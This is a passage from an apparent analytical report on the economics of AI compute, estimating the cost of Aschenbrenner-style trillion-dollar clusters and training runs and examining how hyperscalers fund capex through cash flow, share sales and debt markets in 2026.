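Aschenbrenner's 2024 figures were close to today's, with a gigawatt costing about $36 billion at $50,000 and 1.4 kilowatts per H100. For 2030, he assumed that computing would become six times cheaper but that the electricity needed for an H100's worth of it would fall only from 1.4 kilowatts to 1. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving much faster than that, by about 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Patel puts the newest chips at three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation.

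The table below shows what 100 million H100-equivalents would cost in 2030 if the power needed for each one fell at different rates from 1.4 kilowatts in 2024, assuming a constant cost per gigawatt.

| Power per H100-equivalent in 2030 | Power for the cluster | Cost at $30 billion per GW | Cost at $55 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW (Aschenbrenner) | 100 GW | $3.0 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
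| 0.47 kW (20% gain a year) | 47 GW | $1.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 0.19 kW (40% gain a year) | 19 GW | $0.6 trillion | $1.0 trillion |

If efficiency keeps improving at 40% a year, the two checks agree. A cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would cost between $0.6 trillion and $1 trillion, but it would use about 19 GW instead of 100 GW. Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars is therefore a reasonable price for the computing power in his table, but far too little for a cluster that uses 100 GW. He expected companies to use any unexpected gain in efficiency to get more computing power from the same electricity. If they did, a 100 GW cluster would hold over 500 million H100-equivalents and cost at least $3 trillion.

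This check's weak point is its assumption that the cost per gigawatt stays the same. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, but Nvidia expects the total cost per gigawatt to rise. CEOInterviews' *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment* quotes a 2026 Nvidia keynote in which the speaker said it would soon reach $80 billion to $100 billion. The machine-made transcript is garbled in places and may name the wrong speaker. At $90 billion per gigawatt, the 19 GW cluster would cost $1.7 trillion, although chips that expensive would probably also do more work per watt.

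### What one training run costs

There are three ways to state the cost of a training run, and the figures can differ by a factor of twenty or more. The build cost is the price of the whole cluster. The amortised cost spreads that price over the equipment's life, adds interest and running costs, and counts only the share for the weeks of the run. The rental cost is what a lab would pay a cloud company for the same weeks, including the company's profit.

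Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data centre owned by a hyperscaler costs about $8.5 billion a year. To recover its investment and earn a return, the owner needs about 24% of the price of the servers and network each year, and 13% of the price of the buildings, which last longer. For the $26 billion of servers and network and the $12 billion of buildings above, that comes to $6.2 billion and $1.6 billion a year. Electricity adds only about $0.6 billion. The lifespan of the chips matters much more, since the total would be about $13 billion a year if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

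Rent is higher. In a 2025 podcast transcript published by The Singju Post, Patel put five-year contracts at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, or $50 billion to $75 billion over the contract. He gave the same yearly rate in August 2026, but added that SpaceX had rented out capacity that was already built for $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt.

Patel also estimates that Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train its Mythos model. Pre-training is the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. The figures below assume the full 200 megawatts, so they are upper limits.

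| Measure | Cost of pre-training Mythos |
|---|---|
| Build cost of the cluster | $7.6 billion |
| Amortised cost of two months | $0.3 billion |
| Two months' rent at usual rates | $0.3–0.5 billion |
| Two months' rent at SpaceX's rates | $0.8–1.3 billion |

These figures exclude the experiments that come before a training run. Patel estimates that labs use about 50% of their computing power for research, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for serving customers. A lab's research therefore costs several times as much as its final training run.

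The build cost is the right measure for testing whether anyone can finance a scenario, because somebody has to pay for the equipment before the run starts. The other two are better for judging a lab's yearly budget. Mixing the three leads to large errors. In an earlier interview with Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) pointed out that the big four's planned capex of $600 billion would pay a year's rent on nearly 50 GW. At Epoch AI's build cost, the same money would build about 16 GW. If a $1 trillion cluster had the same ratio of yearly cost to build cost as Epoch AI's model, it would cost about $220 billion a year to own and run, and a three-month run on it would cost $56 billion.

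Patel's estimate also suggests that the largest training runs are still smaller than Aschenbrenner expected. Aschenbrenner's table has a 1 GW cluster in 2026, but Anthropic used less than a fifth of that for Mythos while it had access to several gigawatts. Patel explains that it is hard to coordinate many clusters on one run and that most of a lab's computing power goes to research. He expects labs to put more into training as AI systems take over more of the research.

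### Which assumptions matter most

*Tracking Trillions* tests the cost of the whole industry's building programme in a similar way. Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales, assume that Nvidia gets 75% of all spending on computing equipment, and add the cost of the data centres and power plants that the chips would need. Their total for 2026 to 2031 is $7.6 trillion, of which about $5.1 trillion is for computing equipment, $2.1 trillion for data centres and $0.4 trillion for power. They stress that they are testing assumptions, not forecasting spending.

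Their baseline data centre costs $15 million per megawatt, not counting the computing equipment. Ordinary cloud data centres used to cost about $10 million, but those designed for AI now cost $15 million to $20 million because the chips are packed more tightly and need liquid cooling. They also test $11 million per megawatt, which lowers the total to about $7.0 trillion, and $19 million, which raises it to $8.2 trillion. The total changes by about 8% either way, much less than the effect of different chip prices on Aschenbrenner's cluster.

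Lee and Greenbaum think the useful life of the chips matters most, because companies must replace short-lived chips sooner. Their calculations only partly support this. If chips last three years instead of seven, depreciation (the yearly share of the purchase price that counts as a cost) adds up to $4.0 trillion instead of $2.2 trillion over the period. But the $7.6 trillion stays the same, because it comes from the sales forecasts. Shorter lives would plausibly add hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases, but Lee and Greenbaum do not calculate how much.

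Cheaper chips would reduce the total only if buyers wanted a fixed amount of computing power. Lee and Greenbaum assume instead that buyers would mostly use the savings to buy more. In an AI scenario, lower chip prices reduce the money companies need if the author fixes the number of chips, but lead to more powerful AI if the author fixes the budget.

Lee and Greenbaum list memory prices and companies building their own power plants among the things that hardly change the total. They expect memory prices to fall as factories expand, but memory might matter more to a company buying one cluster, because it still pays the high price if it buys during a shortage. Patel says memory makers are raising prices very quickly.

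Power plants matter less to the total cost. Aschenbrenner assumed that gas plants would cost under $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion for 100 GW. At Lee and Greenbaum's $2,500, the plants would cost $250 billion, which is a quarter of his trillion-dollar price but less than a tenth of what a 100 GW cluster would actually cost. For a 19 GW cluster, the plants would cost about $50 billion.

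Changes in supplier margins could raise or lower the cost of a cluster. Nvidia keeps about 75% of the price of its data-centre chips after paying for their production, so a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. If competition cut that margin to 50%, the chip would sell for $20,000. If chips are half the cost of a cluster, the cluster would be 25% cheaper. But Patel expects suppliers to raise prices because AI labs are earning more from each chip, which would make the cluster more expensive.

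Companies that design their own chips already avoid most of Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, one of the Blackwell chips. A cluster of such chips might cost about 30% less, if everything else cost the same. This is a best case because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturers, and a lab renting them would also pay Google's profit. Epoch AI also compares the maximum speeds on the specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach.

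The trillion-dollar cluster is also less important to the scenario than its price suggests. Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough to build AI that matches humans. He saw the trillion-dollar cluster as the place to train and run superintelligence, or as a fallback if human-level AI proved harder to build than he expected. Microsoft is already building Fairwater, which alone should cost about as much as the smaller cluster.

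## What the large cloud companies can pay from their own cash and shares

The large cloud companies have paid for much of the AI build-out with money from their other businesses, so an estimate of the available funds starts with their accounts.

### The calculation

The extra amount a company could spend without outside money is its operating cash flow minus capex, dividends and share buybacks, plus the savings it can safely use. If the result is negative, the company has to raise that amount. For Northfield, the invented company, $40 billion minus $70 billion of capex plus $10 billion of savings gives minus $20 billion, which is what it borrowed. Without outside money, Northfield could have spent at most $50 billion on capex.

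How much of its savings a company can safely use is a matter of judgement, because it needs some cash for wages, taxes and bad years, and it may owe as much as it has saved. Meta (2026) had $82.5 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, but its total debt was $83.7 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta raises US$15 billion in five-part US bond sale*. Alphabet had $265.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Securities can include shares in other companies, which lose value in the same sell-offs that make it harder to raise money.

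### The third quarter of 2026

The table shows the first step for each company. Amazon's figures cover twelve months because Amazon (2026) reports its cash flow that way.

| $ billion | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | year to September | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |
| Alphabet | third quarter | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | third quarter | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
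| Microsoft | third quarter | about 53 | about 34 | 18.6 |

Of the figures for Microsoft, only free cash flow is reported. The four companies spent about $210 billion in the quarter. The other three spent $165 billion of that, leaving about $45 billion for Microsoft. If finance leases made up a quarter of Microsoft's spending, as they did in 2025, it paid about $34 billion in cash.

Dividends widen the gaps a little. Meta paid $1.4 billion, so it was $3.5 billion short. Alphabet would have paid about $2.6 billion at the 21 cents a share it declared a year earlier (Alphabet, 2025), leaving it nearly $12 billion short.

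Alphabet's quarter included some unusual costs. Without a $5.2 billion European fine, its free cash flow would have been about minus $4 billion. It also spent cash on chips that it plans to sell to other companies. Capex does not include these chips, and Alphabet should recover the money when it sells them. But it had already burned $5.9 billion in the second quarter, its first quarter of cash burn in 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

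Platformonomics puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the twelve months to September, down from $151 billion for the twelve months to June and $209 billion a year earlier. The companies' own figures explain the fall since June. Each new quarter in a twelve-month total replaces the same quarter of the previous year. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow went from $24.6 billion to minus $9.1 billion, which lowered the total by $34 billion, and Microsoft's decline lowered it by another $7 billion. Amazon's twelve-month figure had been minus $7.6 billion in June, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026), so it accounts for $35 billion. The remaining $13 billion must come from Meta, whose free cash flow would then have been about $10.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

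Some published comparisons mix periods. Figures from the research firm GlobalData, published by IT-Online, put Amazon's free cash flow at minus $61.8 billion and Microsoft's at plus $18.6 billion, but the first appears to cover nine months and the second only three. They also put Amazon's capex at $175.7 billion. If that also covers nine months, Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion in 2026 leaves only about $44 billion for the fourth quarter, far less than it spent in the third. In that case, Amazon's spending will either drop, at least briefly, or exceed the plan.

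Oracle could never have paid for its building programme itself. GlobalData puts Oracle's free cash flow at minus $5.4 billion after capital spending more than tripled, and says the company raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its 2026 fiscal year.

### How quickly a surplus disappears

A company can lose a large surplus in little more than a year if its capex grows much faster than its operating cash flow. This would happen if operating cash flow started at a rate of $100 billion a year and grew 20% annually, while capex started at a rate of $60 billion a year and grew 80% annually.

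| | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After 2 quarters | 110 | 80 | 29 |
| After 4 quarters | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| After 6 quarters | 131 | 145 | −13 |

The number of years until free cash flow reaches zero is ln(O/C) ÷ ln((1+k)/(1+g)), where O is operating cash flow, C is capex, and g and k are their yearly growth rates. The next table applies this formula to each company, assuming operating cash flow grows 20% a year. The starting point is the third quarter of 2025 for Alphabet and Meta, the twelve months to September 2025 for Amazon, and the third quarter of 2026 for Microsoft.

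| | Capex grows 30% | Capex grows 50% | Capex grows 80% | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2027 | 2026 | 2026 | negative in 2026 |
| Alphabet | 2034 | 2028 | 2027 | negative in 2026 |
| Meta | 2031 | 2027 | 2026 | negative in 2026 |
| Microsoft | 2032 | 2028 | 2027 | still positive |

Alphabet's surplus disappeared years earlier than a cautious forecaster would have expected in 2025. Its capex grew by 114% in a year, while its operating cash flow fell by about 13%, or 2% without the fine. Meta's capex grew by 80% and its operating cash flow by only about 10%. Amazon's capex grew by 82% and its operating cash flow by 29%. Microsoft's dates are the least certain because they depend on the estimate of its leases.

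By the same formula, if all three companies held capex at its latest level and operating cash flow grew 20% a year, each would be back in surplus within about fifteen months. In practice it would take somewhat longer because of how equipment purchases are taxed. According to Alphabet's 2025 release, a change in US tax law that July lets companies deduct the cost of eligible equipment sooner. Heavy buying therefore lowers this year's tax bill and raises operating cash flow, but leaves smaller deductions for later years.

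None of the companies plans to keep capex flat. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Analysts polled by the data firm Fiscal.ai expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

### Promises that capex leaves out

A company's ability to stop spending also depends on what it has already promised to buy. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The total matches the $1.08 trillion that Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in the company's quarterly filing, and equals more than six years of operating cash flow at the 2026 rate. The filing lists obligations extending past 2031.

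The commitments cover capacity for technical infrastructure, inventory, leases and energy. Some will become capex when suppliers deliver the chips, so adding all $1.08 trillion to a forecast of future capex would count those chips twice. Others, such as electricity and rented capacity, will be running costs that reduce operating cash flow. A scenario test should add only these running costs on top of its capex forecast, but the totals do not show how much of the commitments they make up.

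The commitments would matter most in a downturn. If Alphabet paid the $1.08 trillion evenly over six years, it would spend about $180 billion a year, slightly more than its current operating cash flow. It could probably renegotiate or delay some contracts, but it could not simply return to its 2024 spending.

Alphabet's cloud business has a backlog of $561 billion in signed orders that it has not yet delivered, according to CNA. This covers about half of the commitments, but Alphabet must also pay its running costs out of that revenue, and it will collect the full amount only if customers such as Anthropic can pay.

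### Buybacks, dividends and new shares

Cutting payments to shareholders is the easiest way to save cash, but the companies that are short of cash have little left to cut. Meta reported dividends but no buybacks under its capital return programme for the third quarter. Stopping the dividend would save about $5.4 billion a year, less than a sixth of one quarter's capex. Microsoft has more room, since it has billions left for shareholders after paying for its capex.

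Selling new shares can raise far more. The company does not have to repay the money, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the business. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion in the third quarter through an at-the-market programme, in which a company sells new shares gradually on the stock exchange at the going price. It also sold $28.7 billion of bonds. The $41 billion total was several times its shortfall, so Alphabet was building reserves for later spending.

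Meta's planned stock offering is the largest so far. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) described it as up to $95 billion. Meta has since increased one part by $2.5 billion, so the total could now reach $97.5 billion. But Meta has sold much less than that, and has received even less money.

| Part of the plan | Size | Status | When Meta gets the cash |
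|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible preferred stock | $12.5 billion | sold in October | at closing, due on 29 October |
| Ordinary (Class A) shares | $25 billion | sold in October at $625 each | by 19 November 2027 |
| Class C shares, sold at the market | about $60 billion | planned, with no agreement yet | as Meta sells them, if it does |

The preferred stock pays a 6.5% yearly dividend, about $0.8 billion in total, and converts into ordinary shares in August 2029. Meta is selling the ordinary shares through a forward sale. Two banks arranged to borrow existing shares and sell them to investors immediately, according to Meta's pricing announcement (Meta 2026). The deal fixes the price roughly at today's level, but Meta will receive the money, about $24.9 billion, only when it settles by delivering new shares to the banks.

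The third part is the least certain, because Meta (2026) warned in its launch announcement that it may sell fewer of the Class C shares, sell them on other terms, or sell none. Only $12.5 billion of the headline $97.5 billion, about 13%, was due to reach Meta in 2026, not counting proceeds from any extra shares the banks chose to buy.

The preferred stock alone may not cover Meta's cash shortfall next quarter. To meet its 2026 guidance, Meta has to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow grows in line with the revenue Meta expects, it will be about $37 billion to $39 billion, leaving a gap of $10 billion to $22 billion. Meta also agreed in August to pay up to $18.6 billion to settle claims by US states about teenagers' mental health, and those payments will come out of the same cash.

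Selling shares could in principle pay for much more. Meta's profit per share implies about 2.6 billion shares, worth around $1.6 trillion at $625 each, so the whole plan would require selling only about 6% of the company. But if the share price halved, Meta would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same sum, and investors are most likely to sell when they doubt that AI spending will pay off.

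### Can they still carry the build-out?

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan," and there is good evidence to support him. Amazon's operating margin was the highest in its history, and sales at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, grew by 39%. Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled. Meta brought in $97 billion of operating cash flow in nine months, and Moody's expects it to keep more cash than debt. All of these companies can also borrow, and Microsoft can still pay for its capital spending on its own.

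Murthy Grandhi, an analyst at GlobalData, says companies increasingly cannot fund the expansion from the cash they generate and are turning to bonds, private credit and special-purpose vehicles. Investors also seem to be paying more attention to cash. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's shares fell 7% after its results. Alphabet's fell 10%, while Microsoft's rose more than 5% after its free cash flow beat estimates. One investor told CNA that $300 billion of capital spending at Alphabet in 2027 could scare the market. If Alphabet's operating cash flow grew 20%, spending that much would leave it about $105 billion short after dividends, and half of its savings would cover the shortfall for about fifteen months.

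The two views are compatible because they concern different amounts of spending. The four companies' operating cash flow is now about $680 billion a year, assuming Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft keep up their pace so far. This is roughly what the four will pay in cash for capex in 2026, excluding finance leases. They can therefore sustain the present level of spending almost indefinitely, provided their older businesses hold up, but they have hardly any cash flow left to increase it.

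Platformonomics forecasts that the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion on capex in 2027. If their operating cash flow grows by 20%, to about $815 billion, they would be about $185 billion short before paying any dividends. If it grows by only 10%, they would be about $255 billion short. Brill's forecast of a $200 billion shortfall for 2027 is between these figures. Finance leases would delay some of the payments. Operating cash flow would cover roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the spending, and lenders, new shareholders or savings would have to cover the rest.

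## What debt markets can supply, and at what price

Lenders supplied more money in 2026 than the four largest cloud companies will probably need to raise externally in 2027. By early December, hyperscalers had raised $279 billion of debt, more than 2.5 times their bond sales in all of 2025, according to data analysed by Reuters. That was about half of what all AI-related borrowers raised. The strongest companies could borrow at about 5.5%, but investors wanted more than three times that rate to hold CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

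### What each kind of lender can claim

The price differs mostly because of what a lender can claim if the borrower stops paying. Buyers of investment-grade corporate bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, have a claim on the whole company, so its shareholders bear the first losses. In early November Microsoft offered $25 billion of such bonds at rates of 4.85% to 6.35%, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026).

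Companies with weaker ratings sell high-yield bonds, also called junk bonds. Buyers of these bonds may also have a claim on the whole company, but little may be left for them if the company has already pledged its chips to somebody else. Banks also arrange leveraged loans for companies that already have a lot of debt. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* counted at least 18 data-centre financings in these two markets with double-digit yields. One of them, a $5 billion loan to the neocloud Volta Infrastructure, yielded more than 11% because its banks had to offer a bigger discount to attract buyers.

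In private credit, the investors in a lending fund or the owners of an insurance company bear the losses, and outsiders may not know who they are. UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* reports that the riskier parts of data-centre debt may end up with insurers, high-yield bond funds and business development companies (investment funds that lend to smaller firms).

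A project bond is a claim on one data centre, which a special-purpose vehicle owns. Repayment depends on the building opening on time and on the tenant paying rent. Some contracts let the tenant leave if the building is late, and lawyers told Bloomberg they had seen deals where a delay of 180 days was enough to allow this. In late November the rating agency S&P downgraded the bonds of one developer, Edged Compute, after power delays pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028.

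Lenders who finance AI chips take the chips and the related customer contracts as collateral. If the customer stops paying, they have to rent out or sell chips that lose value as newer ones appear. CoreWeave reported that rental prices for two older generations of chips rose 30% to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). But a shortage caused that increase, and a default would be most likely when customers no longer needed the chips.

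The owner of a finished data centre can also pool its rents or mortgages and sell claims on them to investors. Yields on the safest of these securities rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to about 7%. Morgan Stanley's Carolyn Campbell says that selling them becomes much harder as the cost approaches 8%, because long leases often fix the rent, so the owner can't pass on higher interest. Companies sold about $22 billion of these securities in 2026, which would pay for the buildings for less than two gigawatts of capacity at Epoch AI's construction cost of $12 billion per gigawatt.

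### How the Hyperion deal works

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is a large example of project debt. In October 2025 Meta arranged $27 billion of private debt for it with investors including the bond manager Pimco and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). A deal of this kind has five steps:

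1. A separate company takes ownership of the site. Meta is putting up only a fifth of the cost of its Louisiana and Texas projects, so outside investors provide most of the money.
2. That company borrows from the lenders. The loan is not a debt of Meta's.
3. The company builds the data centre. It has no tenant yet, so it usually pays the interest out of the money it has borrowed.
4. Meta moves in and pays rent, which the company uses to pay interest and repay the lenders. If $27 billion cost 6.5% a year and the company repaid it over twenty years, this would take about $2.5 billion a year.
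5. When the lease ends, Meta renews it or leaves. If Meta leaves, the company has to find another tenant or sell.

The last step determines who bears the loss. Suppose Meta left when the company that owns the site still owed $20 billion and the site was worth only $12 billion. The owners would lose everything they had put in, and the lenders would be $8 billion short. If Meta had guaranteed a resale value of $20 billion, it would have to cover the lenders' shortfall. Richter (2026), in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, quotes Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr as saying that large companies often give such guarantees.

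Most of the project's cost stays out of Meta's capex, but the lenders still depend largely on Meta. They get paid for the extra complication only if the project's debt yields noticeably more than Meta's own bonds. Investors could choose between the two, since Meta sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds in the same month.

### How much room is left

Published estimates of AI's share of the bond market range from 8% to 31%, depending on what they count. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts hyperscalers at 10% of global investment-grade issuance, up from less than 1% in 2024 (The Business Times, *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*). The Bank of England estimates about 8% for 2026, or more than $305 billion (World Journal, *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*). The US Federal Reserve counts all borrowing related to advanced computing, which had reached $680 billion by October.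 Such borrowing makes up nearly a third of investment-grade issuance by non-financial companies, compared with less than 6% three years earlier (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). The Federal Reserve's figure is higher partly because it is a share of a total that excludes banks, which issue a lot of bonds.

The Bank of England's numbers imply that companies sell about $3.8 trillion of investment-grade bonds a year, so a larger share for AI is at least arithmetically possible. The stock of publicly traded computing debt is also still fairly small. Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026) gives the Fed's estimate of over $1.1 trillion, about a tenth the size of the US corporate debt market.

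Individual lenders reach their limits long before the market does. International banking standards generally cap a bank's exposure to one group of connected borrowers at 25% of its core capital, and banks set tighter limits of their own. Funds also limit their exposure to each borrower. If a $50 billion bond fund may put no more than 3% into one borrower, it can own at most $1.5 billion of Oracle's debt, even if Oracle offers a higher interest rate. But most bond indexes weight each borrower in proportion to its debt, so funds that track them automatically buy more as a company borrows more, unless the index caps the weight of a single borrower.

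Some lenders are already close to their limits. A head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank could lend little more to the sector. A bank can make room for a new loan by selling an existing one or passing on its risk, but this can take five months. Some insurers said months ago that they were near or at their limits on data centres, according to a survey by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson.

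Spreading the debt across more vehicles helps less than it seems to. An investor might own Meta's bonds, Hyperion's debt and a loan to a neocloud that rents chips to Meta, and all three would depend on Meta's payments. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, thinks it may soon be hard to find buyers who will accept more risk from the same few guarantors. If he is right, some deals would fail even if they offered high interest rates.

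### The sell-off, from October to December

AI debt had an earlier scare in November 2025, when the spread on a basket of hyperscaler bonds rose to 78 basis points, from 50 in September. The same companies still borrowed far more in 2026. Another warning came in July, when the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which Aschenbrenner founded, lost money on concentrated AI bets made with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more collateral and the fund had to sell, as Realtid's *IMF* recounts.

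The wider sell-off began in early October with news that SpaceX and Broadcom might raise more than $100 billion. This pushed up the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, according to Bloomberg's *AI Debt Spree Hammers Tech Debt as Traders Rush to Reprice Risk*. The main problem was too much new debt at once, since most of the large borrowers were profitable. Oracle added to the worry with a force-majeure notice, a claim that events outside a company's control may prevent it from meeting a contract. Oracle wanted to defer payments if a data centre in New Mexico was late.

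By the middle of the month, insuring Oracle's debt cost a record 288 basis points a year, or $2.88 for every $100 insured, and insuring CoreWeave's debt cost more than 1,000 basis points, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. CoreWeave's shares fell 15% in one day, and its 2032 bonds traded at 77 cents on the dollar.

These prices imply a probability of default. The yearly probability is roughly the annual cost of the insurance divided by the share of their money that lenders would lose in a default, which traders usually assume is 60%. For Oracle, 2.88% divided by 0.6 gives 4.8% a year, or about 22% over five years. For CoreWeave, 10% gives about 17% a year and 60% over five years. These figures probably overstate the real risk, because sellers of insurance also want a profit for taking it on.

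Loans that banks had made for Oracle's data centres also fell in price. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that some of an $18 billion loan for the New Mexico site sold at around 80 cents on the dollar. Some of a $38 billion loan for sites in Texas and Wisconsin traded at around 90 cents or less. Oracle expected the Wisconsin site to open by 2028, but a data-centre researcher thought it was unlikely to open before 2029, a year before the debt falls due.

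The largest companies kept raising money. Around the end of October, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google announced plans to raise more than $131 billion, including an $80 billion credit line that Amazon can use from early 2027 to late 2028. Oracle accounted for $20 billion of the total, half of it in new shares.

Shares recovered briefly in November. CoreWeave's shares, which had fallen about 40% over the previous month, rose 25% on 11 November after its quarterly results. The next day Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive, and technology shares soon fell again. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, then recovered part of it. At about the same time, SpaceX completed a $32 billion debt deal to pay for chips, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Major share indices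 were down only about 4% to 6% over three months, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

The table shows how spreads changed over the three months to early December. Each basis point costs a borrower $1 million a year on every $10 billion of new debt.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
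| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon | 61 |
| Data-centre projects overall | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, which CoreWeave rents | 290 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 |

Black Pearl and Helios each depend on a single tenant, but the rise was almost five times as large for Helios, whose tenant is CoreWeave. Investors were therefore judging the tenant's finances at least as much as the building.

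Total borrowing costs rose more than spreads did, because government bond yields rose too. The average yield on investment-grade technology bonds was about 6%, around 1.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier. On $279 billion of new debt, that increase adds about $3.9 billion a year in interest, which the hyperscalers can easily afford.

### CoreWeave: one company, two interest rates

CoreWeave rents buildings for 15 years or more but sells computing power to companies such as Meta and OpenAI for shorter periods. It must also pay for the buildings and chips before a new site has any customers. Its debt was $46.9 billion at the end of September, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026).

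CoreWeave (2026) reported net interest expense of $846 million for the third quarter and expects $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion for the fourth. Its third-quarter operating income was only $207 million. The company also reports a measure of earnings that excludes depreciation, which was $2.26 billion, or 2.7 times the interest expense. However, depreciation of chips is one of the largest costs of a business that rents them out.

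Annualized, CoreWeave's third-quarter interest is about 7.2% of its debt. The 17.5% is the yield a new buyer would earn on its existing bonds at their current low price, so it indicates what CoreWeave would have to offer on new bonds, not what it pays now. If it had to refinance all its debt at that rate, interest would be about $8.2 billion a year, compared with expected 2026 revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion.

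A year earlier, unsecured and chip-backed borrowing cost almost the same. CoreWeave (2025) sold unsecured notes at 9% and took a chip-backed loan at four percentage points above a benchmark rate, or about 8% in total. Since then, the unsecured rate has nearly doubled, while the rate it expects on chip-backed loans has fallen to a little over 7%. One probable reason is that chip-backed loans leave fewer assets for unsecured lenders to claim, so more chip-backed borrowing makes unsecured borrowing more expensive.

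The cheap loan should cover more than 90% of the spending it finances, and CoreWeave must find the rest elsewhere. It expects customers to prepay about $9 billion within three months, and it has raised about $4.2 billion from convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. Prepayments depend on eager customers and convertible notes on a decent share price, so both sources could disappear in a downturn. CoreWeave plans less than $5 billion of parent-company debt through 2027.

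### What the interest rate does to one data centre

The next table shows the effect of these rates on a one-gigawatt data centre, using Epoch AI's figures of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction. It assumes that the owner borrows the whole amount, repays the debt for servers and networking over five years and the debt for construction over twenty, and pays $0.6 billion a year for electricity.

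| Interest rate | Example | Loan payments per year | With electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | Microsoft's bonds | $7.1 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 7.25% | CoreWeave's chip-backed loan | $7.5 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 11% | Volta's loan | $8.5 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 17.5% | CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | $10.4 billion | $11.0 billion |

The interest rate more than triples from top to bottom, but the yearly cost rises by only 43%, because most of the payments go toward the price of the chips, which the owner has to repay within five years whatever the interest rate.

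The difference in interest rates can still decide whether a company with thin margins makes money. The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if CoreWeave's shares fall, estimates the company's revenue at $9.2 million a year per megawatt, or $9.2 billion per gigawatt. CoreWeave's own revenue and power figures give about the same result. At an interest rate of 7.25%, that revenue would leave roughly $1 billion a year per gigawatt for staff and other costs. At 11% it would leave almost nothing, and at 17.5% it would leave a loss of nearly $2 billion. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and 10% later in the quarter, so its newer contracts should earn more. Patel puts revenue from long contracts at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, which could let some projects survive even the highest rate.

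### What the central banks and the IMF warn about

The official reports of autumn 2026 focus more on how far AI companies' losses could spread than on whether the companies can borrow. The IMF's tone changed most. In October 2025 its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that companies were financing the boom mainly with equity, so a fall need not spread to the financial system. A year later the IMF warned that rising debt could worsen a fall through forced selling. It also saw growing evidence that AI might need less investment than expected, which would make a scenario's dates easier to meet but hurt anyone who had lent against data centres.

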